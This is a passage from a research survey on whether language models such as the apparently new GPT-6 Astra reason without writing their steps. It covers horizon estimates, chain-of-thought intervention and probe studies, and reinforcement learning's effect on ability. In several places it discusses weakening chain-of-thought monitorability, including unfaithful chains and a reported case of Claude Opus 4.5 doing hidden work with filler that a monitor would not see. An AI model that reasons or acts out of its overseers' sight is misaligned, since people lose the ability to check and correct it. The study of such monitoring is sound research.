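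To get a more plausible figure, they added ten invented benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The result depends heavily on the number of invented benchmarks. With one, the horizon was about 1.1 hours, with an upper limit of 219 hours, and with twenty it was 16 minutes. When they left out the nearly perfect benchmarks and invented none, they got 9 minutes, which they think is probably too low.

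The 80% horizon is much less sensitive to these choices. Setting the success rate to 0.8 in the formula for the curve gives

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. In the raw fit, h is 150 minutes and b is 0.28, so t₈₀ is about one minute. With the invented benchmarks, h is 19 minutes and b is 0.55, so t₈₀ is about a minute and a half. The two versions differ by a factor of eight at 50% but only by a factor of one and a half at 80%, where the suite has plenty of questions. Even so, resampling the raw data gives anything from 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes for the 80% horizon.

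One critic objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros. Based on the scores on the longer real tasks, the critic thought Astra might well succeed at 60% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and would conclude only that Astra has no well-defined horizon and that, if it had one, it would probably be longer than 8 minutes. One of the researchers replied that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only a minute or two, so it would surely fail some that take many hours. They agreed that the suite needs longer tasks.

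The critic is right that the one-hour upper limit comes from an assumption. But the real long tasks, which mostly involve spotting sabotage, are also a poor guide to long reasoning. Astra caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only another AI's actions, slightly less than GPT-5.5. The raw horizon rose from 3 minutes to 2.5 hours without any improvement on that test.

### The UK estimate for mathematics

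Competition maths gives a firmer estimate, because Astra solves most of the easier problems and fails many of the harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on such problems and estimated its 50% horizon at 30.9 minutes, almost nine times the 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the earlier rate of growth, an increase of this size would have taken about three years.

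AISI had limited time for its tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems and answers in training, which could have inflated the estimate. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings of December 2026, gives newer figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before it. These are estimates of how long a strong competition student would need. On the maths problems in Ward and colleagues' suite, Astra's fitted horizon was 15 minutes, and resampling gave a median of 24 minutes and an interval of 17 to 41. The estimates for Astra differ by a factor of almost three, but all are well above AISI's figures for earlier models.

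The more a model can work out without writing, the less people can learn by monitoring its written steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### Newly written questions

Another tester suspected that Astra had been trained on the maths problems, and wrote 24 new prompts to find out. Most were multi-hop questions that combined facts in ways probably never published. The tester ran each prompt at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 540 samples per model. The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

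One group of questions shows how accuracy changes as the chain gets longer. To answer the shortest version, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
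| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra can almost certainly name Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, so a missing fact can't explain the drop from 62% to 20%. Instead, the network seems to have had no capacity left for another step. According to the tester, Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol can manage two or three. In Greenblatt's earlier tests, which used different questions, all the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

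The question set is small, and running the same question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would answer others. The tester also chose the most instructive examples to present. Both models scored zero on one of these, a short coded message with a worked example.

The tester says a person who knew all the facts could answer any of the multi-hop questions in under two minutes. Astra often fails the longer ones, even though its estimated horizon in maths is around half an hour. A maths problem may allow shortcuts or let the network try several approaches in parallel, while these questions require it to retrieve facts one after another.

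### Contamination and easy tests

Astra did much better than its predecessors on the new multi-hop questions, whereas contamination should have helped it only on published problems. After seeing those results, the tester no longer strongly suspected contamination. The maths scores also look like the result of calculation. They fall as the problems get harder and rise with filler, which allows extra computation that a memorised answer shouldn't need. Contamination could still account for some of the 30 or 40 minutes, since a few remembered answers to hard problems would lengthen the horizon considerably.

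The shortage of hard questions explains much of the 2.5-hour figure, but not the 54-point rise in Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score, since Astra still fails nearly half of that test. So the improvement was real and large, and the disagreement is mainly about its cause.

### Better pretraining

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave the official explanation in *An Alien Mind*, writing that as pretraining improves, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pachocki sees computing power as the main driver of progress and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. On this view, Astra didn't need a new design to reason internally, because a model that predicted text better would have acquired the skill anyway.

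OpenAI's perplexity figures show that pretraining improved a great deal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models, with improvement accelerating steeply in 2026. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and above 45% with the best recent models. The measurements are for code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Raschka, so they are weaker evidence of gains in, for example, knowledge of rivers and airports.

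The tester who wrote the multi-hop questions found Pachocki's explanation unsatisfying, and argued that greater intelligence is not a mechanism and that something specific must let the network retrieve more facts in sequence. But better training could provide such a mechanism without any change to the network's design. A larger and better-trained network might store second copies of many more facts in its upper layers, as Wang and colleagues' small network learned to do.

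If pretraining is the main cause, models with equally low perplexity should be about equally good at unwritten reasoning, whatever their architecture. The evidence comes from draganover, who thinks architecture can add to the effect of lower perplexity. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical digest of draganover's post, gives the main figures. OpenAI had included Astra when fitting its trend line, which pulled the line towards Astra and made Astra look ordinary. When draganover fitted the line to the earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 standard deviations above the line on a different benchmark.

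Such large deviations suggest that Astra's perplexity doesn't fully explain its unwritten reasoning. The exact numbers deserve less weight, because they depend on how closely a few older models happen to follow a straight line, and on the line staying straight at lower perplexities than those models reached.

### Looped layers

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers criticised the reporting. OpenAI has not confirmed or described the design. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report when models reason less in visible text.

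Pachocki replied publicly that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The limit on depth rules out a network that runs all its layers dozens of times, but it allows a modest amount of looping. Raschka describes an open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs a stack of 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of a 44-layer network. Its developers found that a third pass wasn't worth the extra computation. OpenAI could have looped Astra's layers in a similar way, or used up to twice as many ordinary layers as in GPT-4.

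Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but expects that it helped only a little. Studies of other models support this expectation. One study compared looped and ordinary networks with matched computation, memory use and parameter counts, and estimated that looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 7–18%. This reduction is useful but small compared with a ninefold increase in the maths horizon.

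A small improvement in loss could still come with a larger improvement in reasoning. Raschka discusses an experiment in which reusing layers barely changed how much information a network could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths. The tester who used the multi-hop questions suggested that looping might help even if Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4, because on a second pass the network can again retrieve facts stored in its early layers.

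Even without looping, doubling the depth could help more than one might expect. Each doubling nearly quadrupled the length of calculation that He and colleagues' small networks could manage. Those networks were trained on a single task that they could do partly in parallel, so the same ratio is unlikely to hold for a general model. Still, the result means that Pachocki's factor of two isn't enough to dismiss depth as a cause.

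If looping mattered most, we would expect large gains on chains of recalled facts and little change on questions that test only knowledge. The multi-hop results fit this prediction well. The 25-point gain on graduate-level science fits less well, unless GPT-5.5 could already recall most of the facts but failed to combine them. Sudoku also requires a long series of dependent steps, but sudoku scores improved very little. This is only weak evidence against looping, because two passes may be too few for a typical sudoku.

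Pachocki was also a senior adviser on the November study in which OpenAI credited some architectural changes, as well as lower perplexity, with improving no-CoT reasoning. The study makes architecture harder to rule out as a cause of Astra's jump, but it doesn't contradict his earlier statement, because it may not describe Astra's design.

### Other changes in training

Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training recipes and better data. This overlaps with Pachocki's explanation but also includes changes that might not show up in perplexity. If OpenAI had added many short multi-step questions with immediate answers to Astra's training data, the model could have become much better at such questions while its perplexity on code barely changed. It would then be far above draganover's trend line even if it were an ordinary transformer.

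Changes like this would produce uneven gains, largest on the kinds of task that the training covered, and Astra's scores are uneven. Astra also improved on grid puzzles when it could write out its reasoning. Raschka reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the two ARC tests above, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever caused that improvement probably also helped Astra's unwritten answers on the older ARC tests. The cause could be targeted training or a general improvement in recognising visual patterns.

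Reinforcement learning seems less likely to be the main cause. In OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data mainly affected how well models control what they write. This fits the flat scores of OpenAI's earlier models in Greenblatt's maths tests.

Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, and more often leaves them almost empty. In its system card, OpenAI attributes this to both a weaker tendency to write out reasoning and less need to do so. Shorter chains aren't evidence for any particular cause, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to correct in writing. Raschka notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody has suggested that this is because Sol loops its layers.

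### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train three models on the same data: an ordinary transformer, one that runs the same layers twice, and one with twice as many ordinary layers. Researchers would compare them at equal perplexity on newly written questions with a known number of hops. If the looped model did best on questions with many hops but no better on single facts, looping itself would be responsible. If the looped and deeper models did equally well and both beat the ordinary one, extra depth would be enough. If all three performed the same, the cause would have to be pretraining or the data.

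Raschka describes a recent experiment in which feeding a network's final activations back into its next pass shortened its written reasoning on maths problems. The researchers didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect. The shortening also disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

Developers could test the role of training data by keeping the architecture fixed and adding or removing multi-step questions with immediate answers. Only OpenAI can run these experiments on a model like Astra. If OpenAI changed the data, scale and architecture at the same time, even it can't tell from Astra's results alone how much each change contributed to the jump. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

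Outsiders can compare Astra with rival models. If an unlooped model with similar perplexity could also manage four or five hops, the jump would not require looping. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are recent enough to be good candidates, though their developers would have to say whether they use looping. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published perplexity figures, but a fair comparison requires scoring both companies' models on the same text. The models must also answer without written reasoning, which outsiders can't always switch off through public interfaces. According to Barlark, draganover had to exclude any Claude model that wrote out reasoning in more than 10% of samples.

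GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to compare but less informative. Its result suggests that the first Astra wasn't above the trend by chance. But if the two models share an architecture and much of their training data, any of the three causes could have raised both results. Barlark also gives draganover's estimate for an unreleased OpenAI model, a no-CoT horizon of about 25 minutes with a range of 15 to 50. This estimate falls within the range of estimates for Astra, so it doesn't show whether the jump is continuing. Testing a model on maths problems written after its training ended would at least show how much of such a horizon comes from contamination.

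## Interventions and probes: whether the written steps produce the answer

Models that can solve many problems without writing, such as GPT-6 Astra, still normally write a chain of thought. Testing a model without a chain of thought can't show whether the written steps contribute to the answer when the model does write them. The model might need them, or it might settle on an answer in its first forward pass and then write a justification.

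To test whether the written steps produce the answer, researchers can change the steps and see whether the answer changes, or look for the answer in the network's activations before the model has written it down. Both methods are much easier with open models, so most of the recent results come from those models.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Later experiments followed the pattern of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and let it reason for about four sentences. Then they cut off each chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If it gave the same answer with most of the chain missing, the missing part probably hadn't produced that answer.

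| Questions | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Answers changed by cutting (average over cuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model hardly used its written steps on easy science questions but relied on them heavily for algebra. On logic questions, the steps often changed its answer, but it was right about as often as before, so written steps can influence a model's answers without making them more accurate.

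In another test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model hides information in the phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed its benefit, although some newer models gain from such filler.

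Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the sums got easier and the models got larger. This is early evidence that bigger networks do internally the work that smaller ones do in writing, though it comes only from tasks that are now very easy for frontier models.

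### Reasoning models repair the damage

Models trained with reinforcement learning write much longer chains of thought and often correct themselves, which makes editing experiments harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve. They stopped each chain at one of five points, altered it, and had the model continue from there eight separate times. The alterations included a wrong calculation, an invented fact, scrambled characters and a random paragraph from Wikipedia.

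The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of their eight continuations reached the right answer, but they did so by writing more text. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery and the US Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and resumed solving it. Such passages lengthened the chains by at least 53% in every model, and by 665% in the smallest. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the text didn't matter if the model could keep writing after the edit.

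Paraphrasing did the most harm, unlike in the 2023 experiments. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in untouched chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Several models then wrote about 60% less. The wording mattered here because it affected whether the models went on to check their work.

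Deleting a sentence causes a similar problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back later in the chain, so it measures the effect of the deletion only in continuations where the idea never returns.

### Which steps matter

Some written steps affect the answer far more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed one sentence at a time, had the model continue from that point repeatedly, and compared the resulting answers. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more effect than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact. A model can easily redo a lost calculation, but a different plan may lead to different calculations.

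To score each step, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in it, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with them corrupted, then averaged the two changes. For example, if altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 with them corrupted, the score is (0.02 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.11.

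Many steps scored close to zero. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring ones quickly reduced it.

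Low-scoring steps can still be useful, so Zhao and colleagues' term for them, "decorative", is a little too strong. If a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the check barely changes the answer and gets a low score. The same check might have corrected the answer if there had been a mistake, and there was no way to tell beforehand whether there was one.

Removing the whole chain is much more damaging. He and colleagues found that it lowered open reasoning models' accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens was as bad as removing the chain. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and the model can find it there whatever order the sentences are in, so the sentence result doesn't show that order was unimportant when the model wrote the chain. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of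 each chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

Cutting a chain removes information as well as reasoning, which *CRoS* (2026) raises as a problem with using these tests as training rewards. A model rewarded for changing its answer after a cut can write less informative chains that leave more of the answer to guesswork. A model rewarded for reacting to inserted errors may learn to stop correcting itself. A model could therefore score higher on either test while reasoning worse.

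### Reading the answer early

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose, from only its activations up to some point in its chain. They compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to stop there, and with the judgement of another AI that read the text so far. The models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B.

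On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

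On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, however, the probe started near chance and improved gradually as the chain went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the AI reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the text revealed the answer about as fast as the network reached it. For GPT-OSS, the gap narrowed much less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

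Among DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output, the probe could generally read the final MMLU answer earlier in larger models, as it could on easier questions. The larger models probably already know more of the facts.

An answer that a probe reads from the activations early on can still be a guess that the chain later corrects. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At the 38th step the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer.

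### Easy and hard questions

A study in eleven languages found an even sharper contrast between easy and hard maths. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut chains at regular intervals, forced an answer, and checked whether the correct number had already appeared in the text. Their models were three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They combined the results into a score:

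latent reasoning score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the chain that the model keeps, a(r) is its accuracy when it answers from that part, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in that part. The score is high when a model often answers correctly before it has written the answer.

The largest of the three, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.53 on grade-school problems in English and 0.06 on AIME problems. It scored 0.30 on the grade-school problems in Swahili, a language with much less training data.

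Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took grade-school problems that the 32-billion-parameter model could solve without writing out its reasoning and changed one number in each. In English, the model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the edited problems. Memorisation explains at most that 32%, because about a tenth of the edits didn't change the correct answer. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model still solved 81%.

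The score can count an answer as latent reasoning even when the model has already written out most of the work. For example, if a problem requires adding 30 and 40, and the model has written both numbers but not yet 70, a correct forced answer still counts as latent reasoning. The score can also fall as models improve. A version trained with reinforcement learning was more accurate at almost every length in English but scored only 0.11 on the grade-school problems, because it usually wrote the answer early and then kept checking it.

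Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only reasoning chains where the model couldn't answer correctly without writing and where writing made it much more confident. Even in these chains, the models usually settled on their final answer well before they stopped writing. One sentence typically caused a jump in confidence 4.6 times as large as the next largest. A Gemma model reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%.

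They then corrupted a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains for AIME problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when the corruption came before the jump and the rest of the chain was removed, and 95% of the time when the corruption came after the jump. The second test was somewhat easier, since the model could still read the intact reasoning before the jump. The jump can also be located only in hindsight, because if a late check had overturned the answer, the jump would have come after that check.

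Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results. Part of the reason may be that Scalena and colleagues left out every problem that a model could solve immediately, which removed the cases where difficulty makes the most obvious difference.

### Steps inside a forward pass

Probes can find an answer in the activations without showing how the model computed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model, made of "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how these features affected one another.

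When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The network had therefore used an intermediate step that it never wrote. It also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin at the same time.

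For 36 + 59, one path in Claude's network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the way the network had done it.

However, networks may not make full use of their layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how the later computation changed. Layers in the second half mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next token and had little effect on one another or on later tokens. The model didn't rely more on its deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more reasoning steps.

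They also compared a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger network had spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, including in models trained to reason.

The Dallas result is compatible with this, since two hops may fit into the first half of a network. Csordás and colleagues used only about 20 questions per level of difficulty, and if Llama couldn't do the longer chains of hops in one pass, there was no deeper computation to find. Small models they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the standard design allows this.

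### A faithful chain and a necessary chain

A chain is faithful if it gives the real reasons for the answer, and necessary if the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. A chain can have one property without the other. A model may faithfully write out a sum it could have done in one pass, or it may need a long written calculation that leaves out something important. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak argued that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they test too many tasks that don't need written reasoning. Korbak thinks chains are often quite faithful on very difficult tasks.

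Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this with medical diagnosis in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled about a thousand chains with that fact and about a thousand without it.

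If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used the chain only for other parts of the diagnosis and took the fact into account separately at the end. They took chains that the model had written without seeing the fact, then added the fact just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

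Korbak's argument may still hold for tasks that require long reasoning about what a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become reliable on such tasks, unless training has taught the model to hide its reasoning or write illegibly. Their own examples don't require such long reasoning, since a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any. They tested harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters. But Baherwani and colleagues showed that a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, can also do work it doesn't mention. It used filler to satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without losing accuracy on its main task.

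### Needing the chain and improving because of it

Even if a model can't solve a problem without its written chain, it may be better than its predecessor for some other reason. Suppose an old model solves 20% of a set of problems without writing out steps and 50% with them, while a new one solves 45% and 80%. Deleting the chain lowers the new model's score by 35 points and the old one's by 30. But the new model is 30 points better than the old one with written steps and 25 points better without them, so most of the improvement remains when neither model writes.

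Von Recum and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They stopped chains 30% of the way through, altered them, and had either the same model or another one continue them. The smallest model recovered on about 65% of problems when it continued its own chains, and on 67% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when it continued the small model's chains. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which model had started it. But QwQ-32B still had to write the rest of the solution, so its advantage could come from better reasoning inside the network, better use of the written steps, or both.

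## Base models and reinforcement learning: new ability or ability already there

Reinforcement learning makes a base model much better at maths and programming. The training may create a new ability, or the base model may already have been able to solve the same problems but done so too rarely for anyone to notice. Researchers have mostly studied this question in models that write out their reasoning both before and after the training.

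### Training on answers that a program can check

This training needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with automatic tests. The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
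3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

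The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves sometimes, so there is good reason to suspect that training mostly draws out existing ability. But skills learned on one problem may help with another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can train a model to solve problems its base model could not.

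### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers look for ability that a model has but rarely shows by letting it try each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 80% and the base model 2%. With 100 attempts, the trained model still scores 80%, but the base model scores about 87%.

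Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming problems and maths problems with pictures showed the same pattern. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

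On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training helps a model find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect when a model gains new ability.

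### Lucky answers

Checking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were right, and had an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judge each chain of reasoning several times. The base model caught up given enough attempts when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts, when the reasoning also had to be right. By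 this stricter measure, the training made little difference on two easier sets and none on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts use valid reasoning. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Valid attempts average more than this and flawed ones less, so training makes valid reasoning more common. But the process is slow and incomplete. They repeated the training themselves, and after 180 steps many right answers to easy problems still had flawed reasoning behind them.

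Luck can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. A program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident, yet base models overtook trained ones on programming too. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's successful chains for the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Wen and colleagues count incomplete reasoning as wrong, which penalises a base model that skips steps it could have got right. Their result is strongest for recent competition problems, where a base model can guess the answer but is unlikely to remember a solution.

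### Gains that forgetting hides

A model's pass@k score can fall even if it has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had been able to solve.

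They trace the losses to practice on problems already within reach. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is roughly (7/8)^256, or practically zero. More practice can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it narrows the set of solutions the model tends to produce. Between the 5th and 20th passes, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

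Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They changed the rewards so that wrong answers were penalized even when there was no right answer to compare them with. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The training may have helped the model reach solutions to which the base model already gave some probability, rather than adding new ability. Penalizing a wrong attempt only makes that attempt less likely and leaves more probability for the alternatives, without giving the model a right solution to learn from. Even 256 failures don't show that a problem is unsolvable for a model, since a model with a 0.2% success rate fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

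*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model. On a set of olympiad problems, training on hard examples raised pass@128 from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. Training on the hard examples four times as long lowered the overall score because the model forgot easier problems, but its score on problems the base model had never solved kept rising.

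Differences between the tasks tested could explain why studies disagree. A base model already knows a lot of maths that it can forget during reinforcement learning, but it has little to forget on an unfamiliar task, so gains there are easier to see.

The best-known case for longer training is *ProRL*, published by Mingjie Liu and co-authors in 2025. They used more training steps, a broad mix of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *ProRL* reported a lasting expansion of ability on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. Nguyen and colleagues would predict roughly this pattern.

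One team reached the opposite conclusion from its own training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the team's base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run. However, the team had not tried the *ProRL* recipe, and a difference of one problem could easily be chance.
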